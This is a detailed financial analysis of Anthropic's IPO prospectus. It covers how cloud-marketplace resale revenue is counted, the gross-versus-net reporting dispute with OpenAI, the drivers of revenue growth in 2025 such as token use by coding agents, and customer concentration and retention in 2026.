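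According to 金融界, Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets Claude's price, delivers the service and contracts directly with the buyers. On this view, Amazon acts much like a travel agent selling an airline ticket, and an insurer that buys Claude through Amazon is Anthropic's customer, just as the passenger is the airline's.

Under the rule on major customers, the dollar the insurer spends through Amazon therefore counts towards the insurer's total, along with anything it buys from Anthropic directly or through Google. Amazon's total includes only the Claude that Amazon buys for itself, for example to run its voice assistant. A hundred thousand small buyers on Bedrock could bring in a billion dollars without giving Anthropic a major customer to disclose, even though all the money came through Amazon.

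### How the marketplaces grew

Marketplace sales rose from 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports 48% for the first half of 2026. Fried describes the same share as nearly 50%. McEachran gives 48% for January to September, probably confusing that period with the first half of the year.

The annual revenue figures in Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, make it possible to turn these shares into dollars.

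| Period | Total revenue | Marketplace share | Marketplace sales | All other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million | about $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million | about $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $2.43 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion | about $8.5 billion |

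Sales through cloud marketplaces grew about seventeenfold in 2025, while Anthropic's other sales grew about ninefold. The clouds therefore handled almost half of the year's new revenue. Their share rose by only one percentage point in the first half of 2026, even though Microsoft was by then selling Claude too, having signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. Direct sales had started to grow about as fast as sales through the clouds.

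The fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or an average of 16 cents for each dollar of marketplace sales. This calculation is attributed to Reuters, so it is less certain than the $2.16 billion, which comes straight from the draft. Amazon and Google may charge different rates, and a very large buyer's purchases may carry a lower fee than a small one's.

### Money waiting at the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, but they were collecting 60% of what customers still owed at the end of the year, or about $545 million.

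The difference could arise even if the clouds are not slow to pay, because many of Anthropic's direct customers are subscribers who pay by card at the start of the month and never owe it anything. If the marketplaces also supplied 47% of fourth-quarter revenue, the $545 million equaled about 52 days of their sales, compared with about 31 days for everything else. Fifty-two days is not unusual for business customers, who often have a month or more to pay. The marketplaces' share of revenue may have been higher than 47% by the end of the year, which would make the wait shorter.

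Still, Anthropic warned in the draft that a dispute or delay at the companies collecting its money could hurt its cash flow, even though it has direct contracts with the buyers. The customer percentages don't measure this risk. One insurer paying late would have little effect, but if Amazon withheld a month's payments over a billing dispute, Anthropic would be short of money from thousands of customers who had paid on time.

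### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI criticised the way Anthropic counts marketplace sales well before the prospectus leaked. In an internal memo from April 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high because of how it counted revenue shared with cloud companies. In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and staff much the same thing. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting practice as the principal in these sales. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* was sceptical of both companies, noting that such figures are easy to attack when outsiders cannot see how a private company calculates them.

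Dresser's $8 billion figure appears too high when checked against the prospectus. Anthropic's stated run rate that April was $30 billion. If 48% of it came through marketplaces and the cloud providers kept 16 cents of each of those dollars, their fees came to about $2.3 billion a year. To reach $8 billion, they would have had to keep 56 cents of each dollar. Fees may have risen since 2025, but probably not by that much. The memo may have used a different definition of what Anthropic should count as revenue, perhaps one closer to OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft.

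A better estimate appeared in September, before the leak. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cited a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said that switching to net reporting, in which a company counts only what remains after the reseller's share, would lower revenue by 6% to 10%. The fees in the draft fell within that range, at 7.7% of 2025 revenue.

OpenAI uses net reporting for certain sales, including those through Microsoft. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, explains that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider in these sales and counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. Anthropic counts the whole dollar when Amazon sells Claude. Patience and Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed by Axios, consider both positions defensible. Two companies with the same business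 model can reach different answers. McKenna says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

The revenue split gives some reason to think that each company has described its own contracts correctly. A reseller that keeps 80 cents of each dollar looks like the main provider, while one that keeps 16 cents looks like an agent. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also pays for computing out of its 84 cents. Anthropic's treatment is also open to challenge because the cloud company often knew the client first, sends the bill and runs the service on its own machines. But the SEC let the registration take effect with revenue reported gross, meaning at the full price the buyer pays, although its staff could have pressed for a change. Axios expects the staff's letters, once public, to include Anthropic's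 full argument.

In September 2026 OpenAI gave investors a revenue figure calculated more like Anthropic's. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. On OpenAI's usual basis, the figure was $50 billion, which Reuters confirmed in a report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*.

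OpenAI used the method it had previously criticised for a single comparison. Some readers concluded that it had adopted the method, but Mills reports that it still records only its share of certain partner sales. The episode weakens OpenAI's complaint that the method is misleading, because OpenAI presented its own results that way when investors asked.

The choice between gross and net reporting affects OpenAI's revenue far more than Anthropic's. If OpenAI keeps about 20 cents of each dollar in partner sales, a gap of $20 billion means that partners were selling about $25 billion of its products a year, of which OpenAI counted $5 billion. Gross reporting would raise OpenAI's revenue by 40%, while net reporting would lower Anthropic's by less than 10%.

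This estimate is uncertain because partners may not all pay the same rate. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, by 董, cites a Bloomberg report that investors tried to convert the two companies' figures but decided they lacked the information to do it accurately. Bloomberg also quoted Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who accepts either method as long as a company uses it consistently.

### What net reporting does to the two customers

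Deducting $351 million in fees would reduce Anthropic's 2025 revenue from $4.585 billion to about $4.23 billion. Its operating loss would stay the same, because expenses would fall by the same amount.

The two customers' share of revenue depends on how they bought Claude. Together they spent about $1.1 billion. If they bought directly, Anthropic would count all of it, which is 26% of $4.23 billion. If they bought everything through cloud providers at the average fee, Anthropic would count only $922 million, or about 22%. Each customer would be above the 10% threshold in either case.

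A full switch to OpenAI's treatment would change who counts as Anthropic's customer, as well as the total. If Amazon and Google were the main providers, they would be Anthropic's customers for everything they resold, and the insurer would be a customer of Amazon only.

| Treatment of 2025 sales | Revenue | Two largest end buyers, if they bought directly | The same two, if they bought through clouds | Amazon and Google as resellers |
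|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, as Anthropic reports | $4.59 billion | 24% | 24% | not counted as customers |
| Fees deducted, end buyers still the customers | $4.23 billion | 26% | 22% | not counted as customers |
| Clouds treated as the customers | $4.23 billion | 26% | would not appear | 43% |

In the bottom row, Amazon and Google together account for 43% of revenue, so at least one of them accounts for more than 21%, a larger share than any customer Anthropic disclosed. If the two big software buyers had bought through the cloud providers, they would not have appeared in the prospectus. Anthropic's customer concentration depends partly on an accounting judgement about resellers. That judgement looks sound, but an investor who reads only the 12% figures will miss how much revenue passes through Amazon and Google.

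### Investor, supplier, reseller, buyer and competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other roles in Anthropic's business besides reselling. According to the draft prospectus, relying on a few partners for so much may create conflicts of interest and affect the company's access to computing power. The severity of these risks depends on what each role allows the three companies to do.

The cloud companies have large investments in Anthropic but little formal say in how it is run. Amazon had put in $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes, with another $15 billion available under a financing facility. Amazon valued its stake that month at $190.4 billion, according to Bishop's *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (2026). After the share sale, Amazon is expected to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%,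 Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Their shares belong to a class that Anthropic created mainly for "strategic business partners" and that generally carries no votes. The cloud companies could once have gained influence by offering or withholding new funding, but that became less of a threat when Anthropic raised more than $90 billion from the public.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more power over Anthropic as suppliers than as sales channels. Anthropic needs computing capacity to run Claude, and has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). When capacity is short, a supplier that delivers late or favours its own products can limit Anthropic's sales to all customers, including those who buy directly.

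Cloud companies that resell Claude have power over Anthropic because they decide where Claude appears in their catalogues and how hard their sales staff promote it. They also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could influence how they allocate computing power and market Claude. Anthropic also presents the arrangement as a strength, because the cloud companies' sales staff bring in business that it could not easily win alone.

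The cloud companies also buy Claude for their own use, and Microsoft may be one of the two largest customers. A buyer of that size can ask for discounts or threaten to use another model, and the threat is believable from a company that makes its own.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make their own models, so they compete with Anthropic. Their roles as competitor, reseller and data centre provider cause problems mostly in combination. A company that only resells software can do no harm by knowing Claude's discounts, but Google can use that knowledge to price Gemini just below Claude. A data centre provider might also have a reason to keep Claude off the market if it sells a competing model, whereas an ordinary provider has none.

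### What the clouds lose if they demote Claude

Amazon could place its own models above Claude in Bedrock, or tell its sales staff to recommend them first. This might earn it more from some clients. Amazon gets about 16 cents in fees from each dollar spent on Claude, plus whatever Anthropic pays it for computing. It keeps all the money spent on its own models, minus the cost of running and developing them.

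The plan works only if clients accept the substitute. 程 argues that many want to use several models and would incur costs to replace Claude, so a cloud provider that steered them away from it would lose commissions and annoy its clients. To switch, an insurer that had built its claims software around Claude would have to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff. It could instead buy Claude from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, and Amazon would lose the fee and perhaps some of the insurer's other cloud business.

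The fees alone are a weak deterrent for companies of this size. At the 2025 rate, the three clouds would have earned about $1.3 billion in total fees from marketplace sales in the first half of 2026. Amazon's investment is a much stronger deterrent. A 1% fall in the value of its stake, as measured in June, would cost it $1.9 billion on paper, more than all three companies' estimated fees for those six months. Google has a similar reason for restraint because its expected holding is nearly as large.

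A cloud company is therefore unlikely to remove Claude openly while it sells well. Smaller steps are more plausible, such as offering a better discount on the cloud's own model or reserving scarce chips for that model during a busy month. These would cost the cloud company little and would be hard for Anthropic to prove. They would also slow Anthropic's growth without ending many existing accounts, since a client that already depends on Claude can buy it elsewhere. In this respect the 47% is safer than the 24%, because a large customer that stops using Claude takes its demand away, while most of the demand behind a marketplace sale belongs to the client and can survive a dispute with the cloud company.

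## How business use of Claude multiplied revenue twelvefold in 2025

Anthropic's revenue rose 1,088% in 2025, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue was therefore 11.88 times its 2024 level, which is why most reports call the growth twelvefold. Dividing 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion by 11.88 gives $386 million for 2024, the same figure that appeared in the public filing a month later.

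Revenue rose by about $4.2 billion in 2025. It had grown more than ninefold in 2024, from $41 million, so growth sped up despite the much larger base. Anthropic told investors in the filing that it did not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

### Growth through the year

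The table shows Anthropic's quarterly revenue alongside the run rates given during the year. Most of the run rates are from a list by Galileo Research (2026), and the one for the start of the year is from AllMind.

| Part of 2025 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | The same pace over a full year | Run rates given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $376 million | | $1.5 billion | about $1 billion at the start |
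| April to June | $787 million | 109% | $3.1 billion | $3 billion in May |
| July to September | $1,382 million | 76% | $5.5 billion | $4 billion in July, over $5 billion in August |
| October to December | $2,040 million | 48% | $8.2 billion | about $7 billion in October, over $9 billion in December |

Galileo Research is a little-known source, but its run rates fit the recognised revenue in every quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* also gives run rates of $4 billion for July and more than $9 billion by January 2026.

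Percentage growth slowed each quarter, but the dollars added rose from $411 million in the second quarter to $658 million in the fourth. The slowdown ended in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled to $4.73 billion. Anthropic seems to have been surprised by its growth. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion in October 2026.

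The fourth quarter supplied 44% of the year's revenue and the first only 8%, so the annual total reflects what drove sales in the autumn much more than what drove them in the spring.

### Customers, tokens, prices and subscriptions

A simple formula separates the possible causes of the increase:

revenue = usage customers × tokens per customer × average price per token + subscriptions

Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025. They would account for 19% of the $4.2 billion rise in revenue if Anthropic had sold none in 2024, and 10% if they had supplied all of its 2024 revenue. Usage-based sales therefore supplied between 81% and 90% of the growth.

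Higher prices can't explain much of the growth. Anthropic kept its mid-range Sonnet models at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens all year, and in November it cut the price of Opus, its largest model at the time, by two-thirds. Usage revenue grew at least tenfold, from no more than $386 million to about $3.8 billion. The number of tokens sold must have grown by a similar factor, or somewhat less if many buyers moved from Sonnet to Opus, which cost five times as much per token for most of the year.

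The effect of prices became visible only in 2026. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of that year. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, while its revenue rose twelvefold. Revenue per dollar of computing spending rose from about 16 cents to 63 cents, and was 69 cents in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) also gives the fourth-quarter ratio. Computing costs include the development of new models, so a company can sell far more without a matching rise in that spending if it uses a larger share of its machines to serve customers. It can also do so if its models become cheaper to run.

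Nolan writes that Claude Code and similar products brought in users so suddenly that Anthropic suffered a "compute crunch", a shortage of computing capacity. Its 2025 revenue may therefore understate how much its customers wanted to buy.

### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

When someone asks a chatbot a short question, the model reads perhaps 500 tokens and writes 500 more. The exchange costs a little under one cent at Sonnet's 2025 prices.

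An agent that fixes a bug calls the model each time it opens a file, edits it, runs the tests or retries. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software has to resend the whole history with each one, including the files it has read and the results of earlier tests.

If the first call contains *c* tokens, each step adds *k* more, and the task takes *n* steps, the total input is:

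input tokens = *n* × *c* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A hypothetical task might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and add 2,000 tokens at each of 40 steps. It would use about 2.4 million input tokens in total, more than two thousand times as many as the short question. If the model wrote 500 tokens at each step, the task would cost about $7.40 at Sonnet's list price.

The actual bill is lower because Anthropic caches, or temporarily stores, input it has recently processed and charges about 90% less when that input is reused. Nearly all of the 2.4 million tokens are repeats, so the cost falls to roughly $1.30, which is still about 140 times the cost of the short question.

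The second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. If the same task took 80 steps instead of 40, it would need 7.9 million input tokens, more than three times as many. A customer's spending can rise sharply without any new users if its programmers give the agent longer tasks. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that customers were running more agents, the agents were taking more steps, and each task was using more tokens.

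Some of the extra tokens are wasted. When an agent misreads an error message and spends ten steps on the wrong file, the customer pays for all ten, so a better model can lower the cost of a task even if its price per token stays the same. Rijo reports that Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. Such a saving raises Anthropic's revenue only if customers give its models much more work, as they evidently did in 2025.

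### New models and Claude Code

Better models matter especially for agents because errors build up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 82% of the time. The difference is smaller for real agents because they can correct some of their errors, but a modest improvement in the model can still turn a tool that programmers have to watch constantly into one they can leave running unattended.

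In 2025, Anthropic released several models that it promoted mainly for coding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in late May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November.

The release dates fit the revenue figures only loosely. The run rate had already tripled to $3 billion by May, so most of that increase came from customers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models. The largest rise in dollars came in the fourth quarter, just after the release of Sonnet 4.5, but that quarter also had the slowest percentage growth. The releases probably helped keep customers who could have moved to a competitor, an effect that is hard to see in a revenue total.

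Claude Code's contribution is easier to estimate. Anthropic made the product generally available in May, three months after the preview. VentureBeat put Claude Code's annualised revenue at nearly $400 million in August, about 8% of the company's run rate. That figure reached $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. By then Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate.

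These were high rates reached late in the year, so the revenue Anthropic recognised from Claude Code in 2025 was much smaller. Drawing straight lines between the milestones, and assuming a rate of a little over $1 billion a year in December, gives about $400 million, or roughly a tenth of the year's growth. The true figure may be lower, because Claude Code's revenue probably grew slowly at first and then quickly, so straight lines would overstate the early months.

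Claude Code was thus a minor source of revenue in 2025, despite the attention it received. Most spending on coding with Claude must have come through tools that other companies sold or software that businesses built for themselves. Claude Code may have helped those sales, since programmers who had tried it at home could ask their employers to pay for Claude at work, but no figures exist for this.

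### More businesses and larger accounts

Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in October 2025, according to Claude Financials' *Private Company Research Note*, an unsigned compilation of figures. Tully reports that only 950 customers, or about one business customer in 300, brought in over $100,000 each in the year to the end of September 2025.

The number of accounts spending more than $100,000 a year rose about sevenfold in 2025, according to Claude Financials, while total revenue rose about twelvefold. If large accounts supplied the same share of revenue in both years, the average large account spent about 1.7 times as much as before (12 divided by 7), and most of the growth came from having more large customers.

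However, a count of accounts above a fixed threshold includes both new customers and existing ones whose spending has grown. A company that spent $60,000 on Claude in 2024 and $600,000 in 2025 adds one to the count, although it is an existing customer whose spending rose tenfold. The sevenfold figure therefore includes a good deal of growth within existing accounts.

The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year also grew, from about a dozen in 2024 (Claude Financials) to 500 in February 2026 (Patience). Many of the 500 had probably started with a trial and expanded, since few companies would commit a million dollars to a new supplier straight away. Evidence of expansion is firmer for the following year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers Anthropic already had in September 2025 were spending about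 nine times as much by September 2026.

New customers and growth within existing accounts both clearly added a lot of revenue in 2025, but the published counts are too coarse to show which added more. Growth within existing accounts is the more likely answer, because a business that lets its programmers use coding agents can multiply its token bill in a few months, while new customers usually start small.

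### Menlo Ventures' survey

The most widely cited evidence that businesses were choosing Claude is a second survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on large language models, up from 24% a year earlier, and 54% of what they spent on models for coding.

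Menlo has a large financial interest in Anthropic. It led a $750 million investment in the company in 2024 and runs a $100 million start-up fund jointly with it. Menlo discloses the investment, and its estimates may be honest, but a firm with these connections is likely to know and reach more people who use Claude. PitchBook and InterCapital repeat the 54% figure in their own research but add no separate measurement, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

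Menlo's survey suggests that Anthropic grew mainly because businesses were buying far more AI of every kind. If Menlo's figures are accurate, Anthropic's share rose from 24% to 40%, which would have multiplied its sales by about 1.7 if total spending had stayed the same. Its run rate grew about ninefold during 2025, so taking business from OpenAI and others explains only a small part of the growth. Total business spending on models would have had to grow more than fivefold to explain the rest. That multiple is too rough to rely on, since it combines survey estimates with company announcements and ignores individual subscribers, but only a very large error would reverse the conclusion.

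Spending rose fastest in coding, where Anthropic was also strongest. Because Anthropic held half of that market, it could grow very quickly without winning any customers from competitors.

### How much the two largest customers can explain

The two largest customers accounted for at most 26% of the year's revenue increase, a figure that assumes they bought nothing in 2024. All other customers spent about $3.5 billion in 2025. That is about nine times Anthropic's entire 2024 revenue of $386 million, so their spending grew at least ninefold.

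Putting this limit beside the earlier ones shows how much growth is left over.

| Source of growth | Amount | Share of the $4.2 billion rise |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest customers | at most $1.1 billion | at most 26% |
| Subscriptions | at most $789 million | at most 19% |
| Claude Code | about $400 million | about 10% |
| Usage by all other customers, apart from Claude Code | at least $1.9 billion | at least 45% |

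The first three rows overlap because many people pay for Claude Code through a subscription. Removing the overlap would make the last row larger. So the biggest source of growth was ordinary API use by companies other than the two largest customers, including smaller coding tools, customer service software and businesses' internal systems.

The 26% is the share of new revenue that came through two accounts, not the share Anthropic would have lost without them. Assuming the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the figure overstates the loss in one respect, because some Cursor users would have switched to another tool that offered Claude if Cursor had not. It understates the loss in another, because a popular product introduces many programmers to Claude, and some of them later buy it elsewhere. There is no good way to estimate the size of either effect.

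The two customers probably mattered more early in the year, when they may have supplied about 30% of a much smaller total. For a few months in the spring of 2025, Anthropic's growth depended heavily on them.

### Whether a reseller's spending counts as business adoption

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to estimates by PitchBook and Patience from the first half of 2026. Usage-based sales also made up 80% of revenue in that period, but this is a coincidence, since that figure measures how customers pay rather than who they are. If the same share applied in 2025, businesses paid Anthropic about $3.7 billion.

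Some of those businesses were software firms that resold Claude inside their own products. If both of the largest customers were such firms, only about $2.6 billion, or 56% of revenue, came from other business customers, some of which were also resellers. The share of revenue from companies using Claude in their own work could therefore be well below the 80% that came from businesses.

Leaving resellers out altogether would undercount business use. Suppose an insurance company pays $40 a month for a coding tool for each of its 1,000 programmers, and the tool's maker spends $30 of that on Claude. Anthropic receives $360,000 a year because an insurance company has adopted AI, although it has no contract with the insurer and may not know the insurer exists. If the tool's users were instead 1,000 hobbyists paying for themselves, Anthropic would receive the same amount from the same customer,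 so its accounts would look the same in both cases.

GitHub Copilot is closer to the first case, since many of its users get their subscriptions through their employers. Cursor began with individual programmers and sold more to companies as it grew. If these were the two customers, a substantial part of the $1.1 billion was business demand that reached Anthropic indirectly, though the proportion is unknown.

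A reseller can also buy more than its users would pay for, as Cursor probably did while investors covered its losses on heavy users. Programmers who pay a flat fee have little reason to limit their use, so venture capitalists funded part of Anthropic's revenue from such tools.

Cursor's price change in June 2025 partly tested how much of this demand would survive higher prices. Subscribers got far less use for their $20, and many complained. Yet Cursor's annualised revenue doubled between May and November, so many people were willing to pay closer to the full cost. But after Cursor changed its default model in August, a growing number of its customers may not have been using Claude at all.

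## How concentrated revenue was in 2026

No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which takes its figures from the amended prospectus. The five largest customers provided about 25% of the $33.2 billion total. In the third quarter, customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue.

*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) is a second source for the 25% figure, which it reported from the October filing a week before the amendment. The 10% and 79% figures come only from Sacra, but they are consistent with the 25%, and Sacra's quarterly revenue totals match those Nolan gives from the amendment.

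Commentators disagreed about how much customer concentration matters. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, wrote that it was not a major issue, while Fried listed the top-five share under "the bad (or maybe bad)". Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, was more concerned about the cloud marketplaces, which by mid-2026 were collecting 58% of what customers owed, slightly less than at the end of 2025.

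### Smaller shares, larger bills

The two largest customers' share of revenue fell from 24% in 2025 to between 10% and 20% in 2026. It was at most 20% because neither customer supplied more than 10%. It was at least 10% because the five largest customers together supplied 25%, and the top two of five must account for at least two-fifths of that.

The top five customers' share may have changed less. In 2025 the third, fourth and fifth customers could each have supplied anywhere from almost none to almost 10% of revenue, so the top five supplied between 24% and 54%. The share could have stayed near 25% only if those three customers spent a total of about $46 million in 2025. That seems too low for a company that had already signed a number of contracts worth $10 million or more, so this share probably fell too.

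The largest accounts nevertheless grew much larger in dollars. A quarter of $33.2 billion is $8.3 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion for each of the five. That is three times what each of the two largest customers paid in all of 2025, and four times as much per month. A customer could therefore have quadrupled its monthly spending and still dropped from 12% of revenue to 5%.

One customer may have grown even faster. Ten percent of nine-month revenue is $3.3 billion, so a customer paying just under that amount would have spent six times as much in nine months as either of the two spent in all of 2025.

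Meta's reported bill for Claude Code works out to about $1 billion over nine months. If that was typical of its spending, even Meta spent much less than the average top-five customer.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which they mostly use to judge whether a few sellers dominate a market. To apply it to customers, take each one's percentage share of revenue, square it, and add up the results:

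H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A company with one customer scores 10,000, and a company with 100 equal customers scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large customers much more weight. One customer at 12% adds 144 points, while twelve customers at 1% each add 12 in total.

The two largest customers contributed 288 points in 2025 (144 each). The five largest in 2026 contributed 125 points if each accounted for 5% of revenue, and more if their shares were unequal. A split of 8%, 6%, 5%, 3% and 3% gives 143 points. The total approaches 225 if two customers accounted for 10% each and a third for almost all of the remaining 5%.

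| Measure | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers above 10% of revenue | 2 | none |
| Share of the two largest | 24% | 10% to 20% |
| Spending of the two largest | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion |
| Share of the five largest | 24% to 54% | about 25% |
| Herfindahl points from the largest customers | 288 (two customers) | 125 to 225 (five customers) |

These points are only part of the index, because every other customer adds a little. The fifth-largest customer had at most 5% of revenue in 2026, and no customer outside the top five could have been larger, so the remaining 75% of revenue added at most 375 points. It probably added far fewer, since much of it came from small accounts. The whole index could have stayed above 288 only if Anthropic had many customers nearly as big as its fifth-largest.

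The index also treats customers as independent, which may be wrong here. If the two largest customers in 2025 both sold coding tools, a better coding model from OpenAI could have drawn both away at once. An investor might therefore count them as one customer with 24% of revenue, which scores 576. The five largest in 2026, counted the same way, would score 625. By this measure, concentration fell only if the biggest customers now use Claude for more varied purposes, which is hard to check because Anthropic has not named them.

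### The first half and the third quarter

The nine-month share hides a fall during the year. Sacra's figures make it possible to estimate the top-five share for the first half by subtraction:

| Period | Total revenue | Top-five share | Top-five spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | $33.24 billion | about 25% | $8.31 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 21% | $3.56 billion |
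| January to June (the difference) | $16.29 billion | 29% | $4.75 billion |

Rounding makes the result uncertain. If the 25% was between 24.5% and 25.5%, and the 21% between 20.5% and 21.5%, the first-half share was between 28% and 31%. "Approximately 25%" may be rounded more loosely, but even 24% would leave the first-half share well above the third quarter's.

The five largest customers of the third quarter may also not be the five largest of the whole nine months. If they differ, 29% is too low, because the nine-month five accounted for less than 21% of revenue in the third quarter and must have accounted for more than 29% in the first half to reach 25% overall.

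The top five customers' spending seems to have grown little over the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If the five supplied 29% of revenue in each of the first two quarters, their spending rose from about $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, or 6%, while everyone else's rose 64%. The 6% is a rough estimate because the split of the five's spending between the first two quarters is unknown. But their spending could have kept pace with other customers' over the summer only if they had supplied about half of first-quarter revenue, which is hard to believe.

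Lower prices may explain some of this. Discounts and price cuts together reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and the largest customers are the most likely to have negotiated discounts. They could have used considerably more of Claude while paying only slightly more for it.

Another possible explanation for the slower quarter as a whole, according to Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. Big software firms can often switch models faster than other customers, so a weak period for Claude might show up in their spending first. The revenue figures don't show whether this or discounting had the larger effect.

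### The customers below the top five

More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the twelve months through September 2026, according to Sacra. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%.

The 74% figure is consistent with the accounts. Adding fourth-quarter 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion to the nine-month total gives $35.3 billion for the twelve months, and $26.1 billion is 74% of that.

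If the top five also supplied about a quarter of revenue over those twelve months, Anthropic's income had three layers:

| Customers | Share of revenue | Average spending in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest | about 25% | about $1.8 billion |
| About 11,900 others above $100,000 | about 49% | about $1.5 million |
| About 40 million smaller customers | 26% | about $230 |

The smallest average is close to the price of an individual subscription, which costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. The five largest accounts averaged more than a thousand times the size of the other large accounts.

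Fried also reports that nearly 2,000 customers paid Anthropic $1 million or more a year, and 250 of them paid $10 million or more. A $10 million account would have been 2.6% of revenue in 2024 but was about 0.03% by September 2026, so Anthropic could lose several such customers without a visible change in its total.

The number of customers above $100,000 rose more than twelvefold from 950 a year earlier, about as fast as revenue. The number above $1 million rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April, as Patience reports, and had nearly doubled again by the autumn. These counts may not be fully comparable. A customer that spends $100,000 in its first month counts as a million-dollar customer if Anthropic annualises the latest month, but not if it adds up the past year's bills.

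Half of the Fortune 500 were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these companies make up about 2% of its large accounts. In the third quarter they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. Fried presents this as a reason for optimism because it leaves a lot of room to grow. It also means that most of these companies could stop buying Claude without much effect on their budgets, though the work they use it for might suffer.

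A long list of customers gives less protection if they all buy for the same reason. Lorica warns that software developers have been unusually keen users of AI and may not be typical of the wider market. When code becomes cheaper, companies often write more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. If most of the 11,900 customers mainly use Claude for programming, they are exposed to the same competitors and price cuts as the top five.

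### What 900% retention measures

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This is what a group of existing customers spends now, as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier:

net revenue retention = 100 × (what last year's customers spend now ÷ what they spent then)

Customers who left count as zero in the numerator, and the calculation excludes those who joined during the year. A figure of 900% means the group's spending rose ninefold.

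Most of Anthropic's 2026 revenue therefore came from customers it already had. If the figure covers all customers and compares third quarters, existing customers supplied $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is nine times the $1.38 billion of revenue a year earlier and 73% of the quarter's total. If it compares twelve-month periods instead, they supplied between 65% and 75%.

Outsiders had expected much less. In June 2026 PitchBook estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%, even though it rated the quality of Anthropic's revenue at 9.2 out of 10. Retention of 140% would be high for ordinary business software, where a client pays a fee for each employee and can spend much more only by adding staff or buying a more expensive plan. Token sales have no such limit, because the same programmers can run more agents for longer.

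Net retention can be high even when many customers leave. For example, 100 customers might each spend $10,000 in one year, or $1 million in total. The next year, 60 leave, 39 spend the same as before, and one gives Claude to all its programmers and spends $8.61 million. The group now spends $9 million, so its net retention is 900%.

Gross revenue retention is a better test of loyalty. It counts each customer's current spending only up to last year's amount, so it cannot exceed 100%. In the example it would be 40%.

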